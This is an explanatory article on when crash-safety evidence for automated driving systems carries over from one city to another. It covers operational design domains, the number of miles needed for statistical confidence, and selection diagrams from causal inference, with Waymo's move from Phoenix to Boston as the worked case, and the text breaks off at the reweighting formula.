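# When safety evidence for self-driving cars carries over to another city

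## Operating domains, safety evidence and the question of transfer

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, with no human driver. Companies develop such a system in simulators, on closed courses and on the streets of a few cities. When they later offer rides in other cities, where the roads, weather and local driving habits differ, most of the evidence about the system's safety comes from elsewhere. Whether that evidence applies in the new city depends on what causes crashes in each place and which of those causes work the same way in both. Researchers in causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with cause and effect, call this the problem of transportability. The city or simulator that supplied the evidence is the source domain, and the city that the safety claim is about is the target domain.

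The question of transfer now comes up several times a year. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities in December 2026 (The Straits Times, *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*). Compton (2026) counted 14 cities at the start of September in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Earlier in 2026, Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*).

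### The operational design domain

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) provides the standard definitions and is technically equivalent to SAE's better-known J3016. Its definition of the driving task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or the time of the trip. The taxonomy runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), and the term "automated driving system" (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. Robotaxis use Level 4 systems, which must bring the car to a stable stop without human help if a component fails or the car leaves the conditions the system can handle.

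Those conditions make up the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function" (quoted in BSI, *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023). An ODD can limit geography, weather and time of day, and can require or rule out certain kinds of road or traffic. Standardland's *ODD* lists two examples. One system drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. The other drives only inside a mapped area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

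*Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023) sets out how a developer should define an operational design domain (ODD). Its top-level categories are scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environmental conditions (weather, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). The limits have to be objective. If an automated driving system can cope only with light rain, the developer should write "below 2.5 mm per hour" or something equally exact. Limits may also depend on each other. For example, a car may be allowed to drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but at no more than 40 km/h in rain.

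An ODD describes a product, and the conditions in a city may not match it. ISO therefore has a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions where the operator deploys the car. If a city has conditions outside the ODD, such as heavier rain than the developer planned for, the ADS must recognise that it is about to leave its ODD and respond safely.

Operators also change the conditions in which they offer rides, sometimes at short notice. Waymo paused freeway service in May 2026 and resumed it in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Until November it allowed driverless freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (the company's own unit, which does not match the count of cities), according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways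 after ban in California*, reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, and that the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Anyone quoting a Waymo crash rate for 2026 therefore has to state which months and roads it covers.

### Permitted conditions and how often they occur

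The operational design domain lists the conditions an automated driving system may meet, but not how often it meets each one, which also affects the crash rate.

In an example with invented numbers, an ADS whose ODD includes both dry and rainy weather has 2 crashes per million miles on dry roads and 6 in rain. In the source city, 10 per cent of its miles are wet, so its overall rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 crashes per million miles. In the target city, 30 per cent of its miles are wet, so its overall rate is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2. The overall rate is a third higher in the target city because more of the miles are wet, even though the car, the software, the ODD and the crash rates in dry and rainy weather are the same in both cities.

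In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) define an operating domain as a probability distribution over driving scenarios, because the probability of failure depends on how often each scenario occurs as well as on which scenarios are possible. On this definition, the domain can change while the streets stay the same. In their numerical illustration, adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of driving in one city in autumn and winter, and 9 per cent in spring and summer.

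Operators can also change the mix by sending cars to different neighbourhoods. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) describes a study by Chen and colleagues of an ADS in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas where the ordinary crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet moved towards denser districts, and the expected crash rate where it now drove was more than 30 per cent above the county's. A rate from the testing period would have been a poor forecast for the commercial service, even though both were in the same city.

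### Kinds of evidence and kinds of claim

Before a launch, a company can use four main kinds of evidence, which differ in how directly they relate to crashes in service. Rider-only miles are driven with no human driver or safety operator in the car. Supervised miles are driven with a person sitting ready to take over. In closed-course tests, engineers stage situations on a private track with real vehicles and dummies. In simulation, they run the driving software against a model of streets, sensors and other road users.

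| Evidence | What it records | What is still missing for a crash rate in a new city |
|---|---|---|
| Rider-only miles | Crashes and miles in ordinary service | Grounds for thinking that the ADS and other road users behave alike in both cities; the new city's mix of conditions |
| Supervised miles | Crashes, and the occasions on which a person took over | All of the above, and an estimate of what would have happened without the takeovers |
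| Closed-course tests | Success or failure in staged scenarios | How often each scenario arises on the new city's streets, and how the ADS does in scenarios nobody staged |
| Simulation | Success or failure in modelled scenarios, in very large numbers | Frequencies, as for the closed course, and grounds for thinking that the model resembles real traffic |

Supervised miles need particular care, because the safety operator prevents some of the crashes that the statistics are meant to count. RAND, an American research institute, describes the usual remedy, in which engineers study a takeover afterwards and estimate what the vehicle would have done without it and whether a crash would have followed. These estimates have their own errors. Published mileage totals often mix supervised and rider-only driving, so it is hard to know how much of a record needs this correction.

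The value of the evidence depends on the claim. An absolute claim gives a rate for a place, for instance that the ADS will have fewer than 3 injury crashes per million miles in Denver. A relative claim compares the ADS with human drivers in the same conditions, which requires a human benchmark, the crash rate of people driving on comparable roads. A claim about a scenario is narrower, for instance that the ADS stops in time when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at a given distance and speed.

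A relative safety claim can hold in a new city even when the absolute crash rate changes. Suppose that human drivers in the invented example crash 4 times per million miles on dry roads and 12 times in rain. The ADS then has half the human rate in either weather. Its overall rate rises from 2.4 in the source city to 3.2 in the target city, and the human rate rises from 4.8 to 6.4, so the ratio is one half in both. This result depends on rain multiplying both rates by the same factor. If rain impaired the sensors more than it impaired human eyesight, the ratio would be worse in the wetter city, and nobody could tell that from the source city's overall ratio.

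A successful scenario test may transfer even more easily, since vans and pedestrians are much alike everywhere, but it supports a narrower claim. To estimate a crash rate from scenarios, an analyst has to know how often each one occurs in the target city and be confident that the list is long enough. ISO recommends testing inside the operational design domain, at its boundary and outside it, where the test checks that the automated driving system does not engage when it shouldn't. These tests provide good evidence about the design, but they don't measure how often the scenarios occur.

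Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, treat performance on public roads as the gold standard and testing as the basis for predictions made before road data exist. The miles take time to accumulate, and even then outsiders often cannot calculate a crash rate, because the federal order that requires ADS operators to report crashes does not require them to report miles driven. Scanlon and colleagues write that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous statistical analysis by December 2025, and they appear to mean Waymo, the only company they know to have shared its mileage.

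### How many miles it takes

Operators want to reuse evidence because serious crashes are rare. Suppose that an ADS drives n miles without a death, and that deaths occur independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of a record with no deaths is then e^(−λn). If λ were large, such a clean record would be unlikely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of λ at which its probability has fallen to 5 per cent:

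e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, a million miles with no deaths is compatible with any rate up to about 3 deaths per million miles.

Scanlon and colleagues give 39,345 deaths on US roads in 2024 over 3.3 trillion vehicle miles, or about 1.19 per 100 million miles. If the bound is set equal to this human rate, the required distance is 3 divided by the rate, or about 250 million miles. An ADS has to drive that far without a death before the data alone can support, at 95 per cent confidence, the claim that it is no more deadly than average US traffic. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that RAND's researchers reached a similar figure in 2016, 275 million miles, using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

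The required distance grows as human driving gets safer. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, puts deaths at 39,254 for 2024 and at an estimated 36,640 for 2025. It gives the 2025 rate as 1.10 per 100 million miles, which raises the required distance to about 273 million miles. The distance also grows if a death occurs during the test. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and showing that an ADS matches the 2024 rate takes about 400 million miles. To show that its ADS is twice as safe as human drivers, a company needs about 500 million miles with no deaths.

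RAND divided deaths by miles. The blog Driverless Future objects to this measure because one crash can kill several people, for reasons that may have little to do with how well anyone drove. In the figures it uses, 35,091 people died in 32,166 fatal crashes. Counting crashes instead of deaths makes only a small difference, lowering the human rate by about 8 per cent and lengthening the required distance by about 9 per cent.

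No company can drive such distances in a new city before it opens there. Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, began driverless rides in Las Vegas on December 2, 2026 with about 24 vehicles. It had driven a little over 1 million miles in the city, including miles with human monitors on board, according to BOL News' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches its first driverless Uber robotaxi service in Las Vegas*. Even if all those miles had been rider-only and free of deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 250 times the national human rate. Assuming each car drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would need about 200 years to reach 250 million miles.

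Less serious crashes are more common, so it takes fewer miles to compare their rate with that of human drivers. Using US figures from about a decade ago, Driverless Future calculated that 5.4 million miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate for such crashes. For police-reported crashes of every kind, the figure was 1.5 million miles. A mid-sized fleet can drive that far in about a year, but most of the crashes it records will be minor. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that around 80 per cent of the crashes involving Waymo's cars in the county in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1 per cent caused a suspected serious one. To estimate deaths from minor crashes, an analyst has to assume a fixed ratio between them, but that ratio varies with speed, road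 type and the number of pedestrians, all of which differ between cities.

So operators use evidence from miles driven elsewhere. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, assessors currently tend either to count this evidence in full or to discard it. Counting it in full can produce false confidence. Discarding it means that a company with an excellent record in five cities starts in the sixth as if it had never driven, which seems equally hard to defend.

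The derivation of 3/n also shows why miles cannot simply be added together. It assumes a constant rate λ, but in practice λ is an average over some mix of cities, weather and software versions, and the bound applies to that mix. If a company has driven 250 million miles without a death, nearly all in dry places, its bound is for dry places. Applying it to a rainy city requires a further assumption, which can be stated exactly in the vocabulary of causal inference.

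### Causes, mechanisms and what stays the same

A *variable* is anything that can take different values from one mile to the next. The invented example needs only four: the weather, the speed of the surrounding traffic, who is driving (the ADS or a human), and whether a crash occurs. A *mechanism* is the process by which a variable's causes determine its value. One mechanism is how drivers adjust their speed to rain, and another is how a wet road, fast traffic and the driver's skill combine to produce a crash.

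A *causal diagram* is a drawing with one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from weather to traffic speed, and from weather, traffic speed and driver to crash. Weather affects crashes directly because wet roads lengthen braking distances. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on another. With no arrow from weather to driver, the analyst is claiming that the operator sends out its cars as readily in rain as in sunshine.

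That claim is often false. Suppose the operator in the source city keeps most of its cars in the depot on wet days, so that only 2 per cent of the ADS's miles are wet, while human drivers still cover 10 per cent of theirs in rain. The recorded rate for the ADS is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 6 = 2.08 crashes per million miles, against 4.8 for humans, a ratio of 0.43. The true ratio in either weather is 0.5. The ADS looks better than it is because a smaller share of its miles were in rain. This distortion is called *confounding*. It occurs when a common cause, here the weather, affects both who is driving and how likely a crash is.

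An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(·) for it. In the records, the crash rate given that the ADS is driving is 2.08. The crash rate given do(ADS drives) is 2.4, which is the rate if the ADS drove all the city's miles, wet and dry. In the diagram, an intervention removes every arrow that points into the variable, so the weather no longer influences who drives. A safety claim about a launch is nearly always a claim about the effect of an intervention, because the operator decides to put the ADS on the road and wants to know what will follow.

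*Distribution shift* means any difference between the probabilities that govern the source data and those that govern the target. Its consequences depend on what differs. If the target city only has more rain, the rates of 2 and 6 still hold there, and the analyst needs only a weather record to calculate the overall rate of 3.2. But if drivers slow down in rain in the source city and not in the target city, a mechanism has changed, and the analyst could not detect this from a weather record. The wet rate in the target city might then be 9 instead of 6, and the overall rate 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1.

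*Invariance* is the assumption that a mechanism is the same in source and target. An analyst can accept it for some mechanisms and reject it for others. It is perhaps easiest to defend for how the ADS responds to a wet road, provided that the operator uses the same software and sensors in both cities. Even then it may not hold if the vehicles differ. Waymo introduced a new vehicle, the Ojai, in May 2026, which the Los Angeles Times describes as better equipped for extreme weather, so miles from the older cars come from a different machine. Invariance is harder to defend for the behaviour of other road users, because the operator has no control over them.

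An analyst cannot tell from the source city's crash records whether drivers in the target city respond to rain in the same way. That requires observations from the target city or an independent reason to expect the two populations to behave alike. Either way, the analyst first has to specify which mechanisms might differ between the cities, usually by adding a marker called a selection node to the causal diagram for each one.

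## Selection diagrams as a record of how two cities differ

Researchers writing about whether results carry over from one place to another tend to list what could go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call these lists "threats" and object that hardly anyone states the conditions under which a result may be carried over. They think this is partly for social reasons, since naming a threat makes a researcher look prudent but stating an assumption invites criticism of it. Their remedy is to have the analyst put the assumptions on paper in a selection diagram, which they had proposed earlier in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*.

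### Where the nodes go

The definition starts from a structural causal model, in which each variable V is a function f of its direct causes and unmeasured background factors U. If V is whether a crash occurs, f describes the physics of braking and impact, and U might include tyre wear or a patch of spilled oil. The source domain has the function f and the background probabilities P(U), while the target domain has f* and P*(U).

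Pearl and Bareinboim then build the selection diagram in two steps:

1. Copy every arrow from the causal diagram that the two domains share.
2. Add a selection node with an arrow into V wherever f might differ from f*, or P(U) from P*(U).

A node can stand for a difference in the rule that determines a variable or in the background factors that affect it. Drivers in two cities may follow the same rule at a yellow light and still behave differently on average, because more of them are tired or drunk in one city. Tiredness and drunkenness are background factors, so the analyst adds a node to drivers' behaviour even though the rule is the same.

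*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012), an earlier lecture, placed a node wherever a difference exists. Because the 2014 wording uses "might", not knowing whether two cities differ is already a reason to add a node, and the analyst needs grounds for leaving one out.

The substantive claims in a selection diagram are its missing nodes, because an analyst who leaves a variable without a selection node assumes that its mechanism is the same in both cities. Similarly, the missing arrows carry the information in an ordinary causal diagram, as Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*. An analyst who adds a selection node to every variable avoids wrongly assuming that the cities share a mechanism, but has no reason to think they share any, and so cannot carry any evidence over.

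In the invented example, the forecast for the wetter city was 3.2 crashes per million miles, or 4.1 if drivers there didn't slow down in rain. An analyst who calculates 3.2 has put a selection node on weather but not on traffic speed. If traffic speed needed one too, because drivers there don't slow down in rain, then 3.2 is too low by more than a fifth.

### Los Angeles, New York and a misleading proxy

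Pearl and Bareinboim explain the idea with three versions of one medical study. Researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles to measure the effect of a treatment on an outcome. They want to know the effect in New York City, where they can observe people but not run a trial.

In the simplest version, New Yorkers are older on average. The selection node points to age. No node points to the outcome, so the analyst is assuming that the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in either city. On that assumption, the analyst keeps the Los Angeles effect for each age group and averages the effects using New York's ages. (An expression for such a calculation is a transport formula.)

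The next version has the same treatment and outcome, but nobody has measured age. The researchers have instead recorded language proficiency, which varies with age but does not itself affect the treatment or the outcome. Proficiency scores differ between the cities. If New Yorkers are as old as Angelenos but acquire language skills earlier in life, the node points to proficiency, and the overall Los Angeles effect holds in New York without adjustment. If New Yorkers are older, the node points to age, and the unadjusted effect is wrong for New York. The recorded data fit both diagrams equally well, so more data of the same kind would not help the analyst choose between them.

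Averaging the effects by proficiency score, as one would by age, is not a safe default. Age affects how people respond to treatment, and New Yorkers may be in a quite different age group from Angelenos with the same score.

In the third version, the treatment changes a biological marker that affects the outcome, as when a drug changes cholesterol levels, which affect heart disease. The marker responds differently to the treatment in the two populations, so the node points to the marker. The analyst can keep the trial's results on outcomes at each level of the marker, and needs from New York only the marker levels that occur with and without treatment. This works if the response itself has changed. If the populations differ instead in some unmeasured factor that influences both who takes the treatment and the level of the marker, the analyst has to use the same figures in a different calculation.

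Pearl and Bareinboim also describe this third case as one city at two different times. Once doctors accept cholesterol as a predictor of heart disease, companies start selling products that lower it, which changes how cholesterol relates to the original drug. A developer that uses hard braking as a stand-in for crashes could have a similar problem. If its engineers tune the software to brake more gently, there will be fewer hard-braking events, but whether crashes also fall depends on a mechanism that the engineers may also have changed.

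Driving has a problem similar to the language case, because weather records often contain a label where the analyst needs a measurement. Koopmann and colleagues give two official definitions of heavy rain. The American one starts at 7.6 mm in an hour, and the German weather service's starts at 10 mm. An hour with 9 mm of rain therefore counts as heavy only under the American definition, though the road is equally slippery whichever definition is used.

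Suppose the analyst in the invented example has no rain measurements, only a "wet" or "dry" label for each mile. The source city's labels are accurate, so its rates of 2 on dry roads and 6 in rain are correct. In the target city, 30 per cent of miles are labelled "wet", a figure with at least two possible explanations.

| | It rains more in the target city | The target city also labels damp roads "wet" |
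|---|---|---|
| The selection node points to | Rain | The label |
| Miles driven in real rain | 30% | 10% |
| Crash rate on miles labelled "wet" | 6 | 3.3 |
| Overall crash rate | 3.2 | 2.4 |

In the right-hand column, only a third of the miles labelled "wet" are really rainy. The rest have the dry rate of 2, so the average rate for miles labelled "wet" is 3.3. An analyst who reweighted by label would forecast 3.2 for a city whose actual rate is 2.4. The analyst could detect the mislabelling with a rain gauge, but not by collecting more labels.

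The opposite mistake is more dangerous and harder to notice. If the target city has rain on 30 per cent of its miles but applies the label only to heavier rain, its records may show 10 per cent, the same as the source city's. An analyst would see no difference and carry over the rate of 2.4 when the true rate is 3.2.

### From Phoenix to Boston

Waymo carries passengers in Phoenix and wants to do so in Boston once Massachusetts passes a law allowing it. Boston 25 News' *Autonomous vehicles gaining momentum in Massachusetts* (2026) reports that the company has been collecting data on the state's winters and complicated road layouts. Boston's chief of streets, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, was sceptical when Waymo tested there with human drivers. "Driving here is not like driving in the rest of the country," he said, according to CBS News' *Waymo wants Massachusetts to legalize driverless cars as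 it makes plans*. An analyst can break that remark into separate claims and check each one.

The easiest way to draw the diagram is to start from the crash and work backwards. Whether a crash occurs depends on the encounter (who meets the car, at what distance and speed), on what the car does, on what the other road user does, and on conditions such as a wet surface. The car's action depends on the encounter, the conditions, the software version, and the maps and local configuration the operator has loaded. The encounter depends on road users' habits, the conditions and the local rules. A crash also leads to a crash report, which is usually all that outsiders see.

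The table lists the nine variables with their direct causes and a provisional answer on whether moving from Phoenix to Boston adds a selection node.

| Variable | Direct causes | Add a node for Boston? | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions (weather, light, road type) | None in the diagram | Yes | Boston's weather records and an inventory of its streets |
| Signs and local rules | None in the diagram | Yes | A survey of signs, and of state and city traffic law |
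| Software version | None in the diagram | No, if both fleets run the same release | Release logs for the Phoenix miles and the planned launch |
| Behaviour of other road users | Conditions; signs and rules | Yes | Roadside video of speeds, gaps and yielding, sorted by weather and road type |
| Maps and local configuration | Signs and rules; road type | Yes | A comparison of settings, and of map errors found on the street |
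| Encounter | Conditions; signs and rules; behaviour of others | Yes | Counts of each kind of encounter per mile in supervised driving in Boston |
| The car's action | Encounter; conditions; software; maps and configuration | No, if the hardware and remote help are also the same | The car's responses to matching encounters in both cities |
| Crash | Encounter; the car's action; behaviour of others; conditions | No, if the record of conditions is detailed enough | Braking tests on Boston's road surfaces |
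| Crash report | Crash | Perhaps | Reports checked against the cars' own logs |

The software version, the car's action and the crash are the three rows with a "no". The case for using the Phoenix miles in Boston depends mainly on the last two. An analyst who accepts them is claiming that the car would act the same way in both cities, given the same encounter, the same conditions and equally good maps, and that the same manoeuvre would lead to a crash equally often. The other nodes limit what carries over, but a team can measure many of them before the car takes any passengers.

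Weather is easier to account for than behaviour because Boston has decades of weather records. City councillor Ed Flynn told a hearing that he worried about double-parked cars and delivery drivers, constant summer roadworks and winter snow banks, according to CBS News. Each of these produces encounters that are presumably rarer in Phoenix, or leaves other drivers less room to get out of the way.

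Snow also shows why some rows may need splitting. Two cities with the same snowfall can have very different road conditions the next morning, depending on how soon the ploughs arrive. After the winter of 2025–26, a Waymo representative said the company was learning "how each city responds to snow", including road maintenance, closures and changes to public transport (Hunt, 2026, *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*). An analyst could draw snowfall and road surface as separate variables with an arrow between them, and put a selection node on the road surface to represent the city's snow clearance.

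The placement of some nodes also depends on how finely the analyst describes conditions. If the analyst records Boston's cobblestones as a road type, they are one more condition whose frequency differs between the cities, and the node on conditions covers them. If the analyst distinguishes only arterial and residential streets, the road surface becomes an unmeasured background factor in braking distance. The crash variable then needs its own node, and one of the two claims that the transfer depends on no longer holds.

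An operator can also simplify the diagram by narrowing its service. Koopmann and colleagues study reduced friction between tyre and road, which they trace to causes such as precipitation and temperature. They consider a rule that keeps the car off the road when at least 10 mm of rain falls in an hour and the temperature is at or below freezing. A Boston service with such a rule would not need evidence from Phoenix about driving in freezing downpours, which Phoenix could hardly supply, but its safety claim would cover fewer days.

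### When the same software is not the same mechanism

Operators most readily defend the "no" entry for the car's action. Waymo wrote in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that "the same Waymo Driver navigating foggy San Francisco can navigate snowy Denver", and that the system lowers its speed and adjusts its braking when it detects poor traction. This adjustment does not call for a selection node. The car drives differently in Denver because the road is different, but the mechanism, which is the rule that links the road to the driving, stays the same.

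Other differences do change the rule, or give it inputs that the diagram omits. Before driverless testing in Detroit, Waymo mapped the streets and then integrated its software with local lighting and traffic safety configurations, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026). Two cars with identical code may therefore act differently at the same kind of junction because one has a newer map or a different setting. An analyst can add maps and configuration to the diagram as separate variables, as in the table. If they are left inside "software", the car's action needs a selection node, because one of its unmeasured causes differs between the cities.

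The hardware can differ too. According to the Detroit article, the Ojai has newer radar, lidar (laser ranging) and cameras than Waymo's older Jaguars. If the Phoenix miles came largely from Jaguars and Boston received Ojais, the analyst would have to add vehicle generation as a variable or put a selection node on the car's action. The newer sensors may well make the car safer, but a selection node marks any difference between the cities, even one that improves safety.

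A car's behaviour also depends partly on other cars and on people elsewhere. Waymo describes each vehicle as a mobile weather station that shares its readings with the rest of the fleet in the city. Twenty cars in a newly opened city will collect far fewer readings than several hundred in an old one, so news of an icy street may reach a car there later. Staff in an operations centre can also help a car that can't determine how to proceed, either by advising it (remote assistance) or by steering it (remote driving). *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) examines how the ODD affects the choice between the two. If double-parked vans made Boston's cars request help twice as often, and the operator kept the same number of staff, each car would wait longer for an answer even though its software hadn't changed.

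A single city can also change within a few months. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 and put tighter weather limits on them after some of its cars drove onto flooded roads in Texas. An analyst who pools Phoenix miles from before and after that change assumes that it did not affect the rate in question.

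### Miles that the operator chose to drive

Selection nodes mark differences in how two cities work, not how the operator decided which miles to drive. Pearl and Bareinboim restrict their 2014 paper to differences that arise in nature, and treat differences due to sampling as a separate problem, sampling selection bias. Robotaxi data have both problems, so the similar names can cause confusion.

Storms are the clearest case, because Waymo may stop service during intense rain or when flash floods are possible. It monitors forecasts, alerts and live conditions to decide, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). In May 2026 it suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, and said it would also limit access to areas prone to flash flooding. It had already paused service in San Francisco because of a flash flood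 warning (KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). Waymo also paused freeway driving in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction zones, as Semafor reported in *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). The company's record therefore lacks most of the worst weather, some flood-prone areas and, for a time, freeways.

The screening is also imperfect. In Atlanta, an empty Waymo car stopped in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning (CBS News, *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*). In November, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. on a day of heavy rain, and at least two of its cars blocked flooded streets (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). A few storm miles therefore get into the data, and how many depends on how quickly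 storms develop and how good the local forecasts are, which both vary from city to city.

The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose that in the invented example the source city's wet rate of 6 comes entirely from light and moderate rain, because the operator always stops in time for a storm, and that the rate in a storm, which nobody has observed, would be 20. If storms in the target city arrive with less warning, so that a tenth of its wet miles are driven in storms, its wet rate becomes 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.4. The overall rate rises from 3.2 to about 3.6, even though the car's response to rain and the suspension policy are the same in both cities.

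Driving more miles in the source city under the same policy would not reveal this. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) distinguishes chance error, which tends to shrink as the sample grows, from selection bias, which does not. Ten million more miles of moderate rain would make the figure of 6 more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about the storm rate.

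Selection can also make unrelated variables look related, or hide a real relationship. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a clinical study that includes only people with Alzheimer's disease. Hearing and blood glucose are unrelated in the wider population, but a doctor who applied standard methods to these patients would conclude that one affects the other. The paper shows that adding nodes to an ordinary diagram does not correct this error. Similarly, if a self-driving car operator suspended service only when heavy rain coincided with heavy traffic, nearly all the heavy-rain miles in its record would come from quiet streets, and heavy rain would look less dangerous than it is.

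One solution is to include the sampling in the diagram. *Study design in causal models* (2012) allows arrows from the study area to every mechanism that differs between areas, and a separate arrow to a node for inclusion in the sample. For robotaxis, that node would represent whether the operator drives a given mile, and the forecast, the road type and the city would have arrows into it. The analyst can then separate two easily confused questions: whether Boston's drivers differ from Phoenix's, and whether the company would choose its miles in Boston as it did in Phoenix.

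### What the analyst has to know already

A selection diagram assumes that the two cities share a causal diagram. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) builds this shared diagram by including every variable and arrow that occurs in either population, provided that the variables come in the same order in time in both. This condition fails if one city sets its speed limits according to how fast people already drive, while the other sets them by a general rule that drivers then follow. The arrow between limit and speed then points in opposite directions in the two cities. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method does not cover such reversals.

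The diagram must also be acyclic, which means that no chain of arrows may lead from a variable back to itself. Driving has many such loops. At a merge, the robotaxi slows because a van is edging in, and the van edges in because the robotaxi has slowed. Koopmann and colleagues, following Pearl, note that cycles can appear when an analyst combines detailed variables into broad ones. The usual solution is to divide the encounter into moments, so that what the van does in one second affects what the car does in the next. The nine-variable diagram instead treats the other driver's behaviour as happening before the car acts, which is tolerable for a parked van but poor for a contested merge.

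Knowledge of which mechanisms differ has to come from outside the data, as the language example showed. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this requires more of the analyst than an ordinary causal diagram does. Experience in several cities can supply some of that knowledge. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) treats the setting in which data are collected as a variable, so that researchers can run standard algorithms for finding causal structure on the pooled records. With data from 15 cities, an algorithm might find that yielding to pedestrians varies by city even after accounting for weather and road type, which would be a good reason to put a node on road users' behaviour. If yielding hardly varied across the 15, an analyst would have some reason to expect the same in a sixteenth city such as Boston, though Boston could still differ.

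A node also doesn't show how large a difference is. A trivial difference in lane markings and a major difference in how people drive look the same in the diagram, and an analyst who adds a node wherever the cities might differ will soon have nodes everywhere. Analysts therefore need numbers to decide which differences are too small to matter for the claim at hand.

The list of variables may be incomplete. ODD taxonomies are a sensible starting point. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) uses a widely adopted model with six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. An analyst can check each layer for differences between Phoenix and Boston. But the layers describe the car's surroundings, so they leave out staffing in the operations centre,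 the policy on storms and the rules for reporting crashes, all of which can differ between cities. Courtesy is also hard to capture. Shinde and colleagues distinguish written traffic law from the behaviour that road users expect of one another, which is harder to specify.

Engineers can also start from the accident they want to prevent. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, do this for a car that parks itself. They break down a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, using a fault tree, which charts the combinations of events that lead to it. From those events they identify measurable conditions, including fog, sun angle, lighting and speed. They then revise the limits on those conditions when simulated drives reveal failures within limits that had looked safe. This revision can correct the limit on a listed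 condition, but it would not have added sun angle if the list had left it out.

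## Transport formulas and when results can be reweighted

A selection diagram uses selection nodes to mark the mechanisms that may differ between two cities. To find out whether a crash rate from one city can be used in the other, an analyst traces every path from a selection node to the crash. If the measured variables block all of these paths, a formula converts the first city's results into a result for the second.

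### Blocked paths

A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Pearl and Bareinboim give the standard test. A set of variables blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. A variable in the set sends out an arrow along the path.
2. Two arrows on the path meet head to head at some variable, called a collider, and neither that variable nor anything it affects is in the set.

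Rain affects traffic speed, which in turn affects crashes. An analyst can block this path by comparing only miles with the same traffic speed. Rain also affects crashes directly, and that path stays open until the analyst holds rain fixed too.

Conditioning on a collider, by contrast, opens a path between its causes that was blocked before. Wet roads and tired drivers both cause crashes, and in this example neither affects the other. They are unrelated over all miles, but an analyst who looks only at crashes will find them related, because a crash on a dry road is more likely to have involved a tired driver.

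A set of variables *d-separates* two other variables when it blocks every path between them. The two are then independent given the set, meaning that once the analyst knows the values in the set, learning one of the two provides no further information about the other. This holds however strong the effects are, so an analyst can check it on the diagram before collecting any data.

### The reweighting formula

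Let X be who drives (the ADS or a human), Y whether a crash occurs on a given mile, and Z a set of measured conditions such as weather and light. P stands for probabilities in the source city and P* for those in the target. S stands for the selection nodes, and s* for the setting that represents the target. The analyst wants P*(y | do(x)), the probability of a crash in the target city if the ADS drives.

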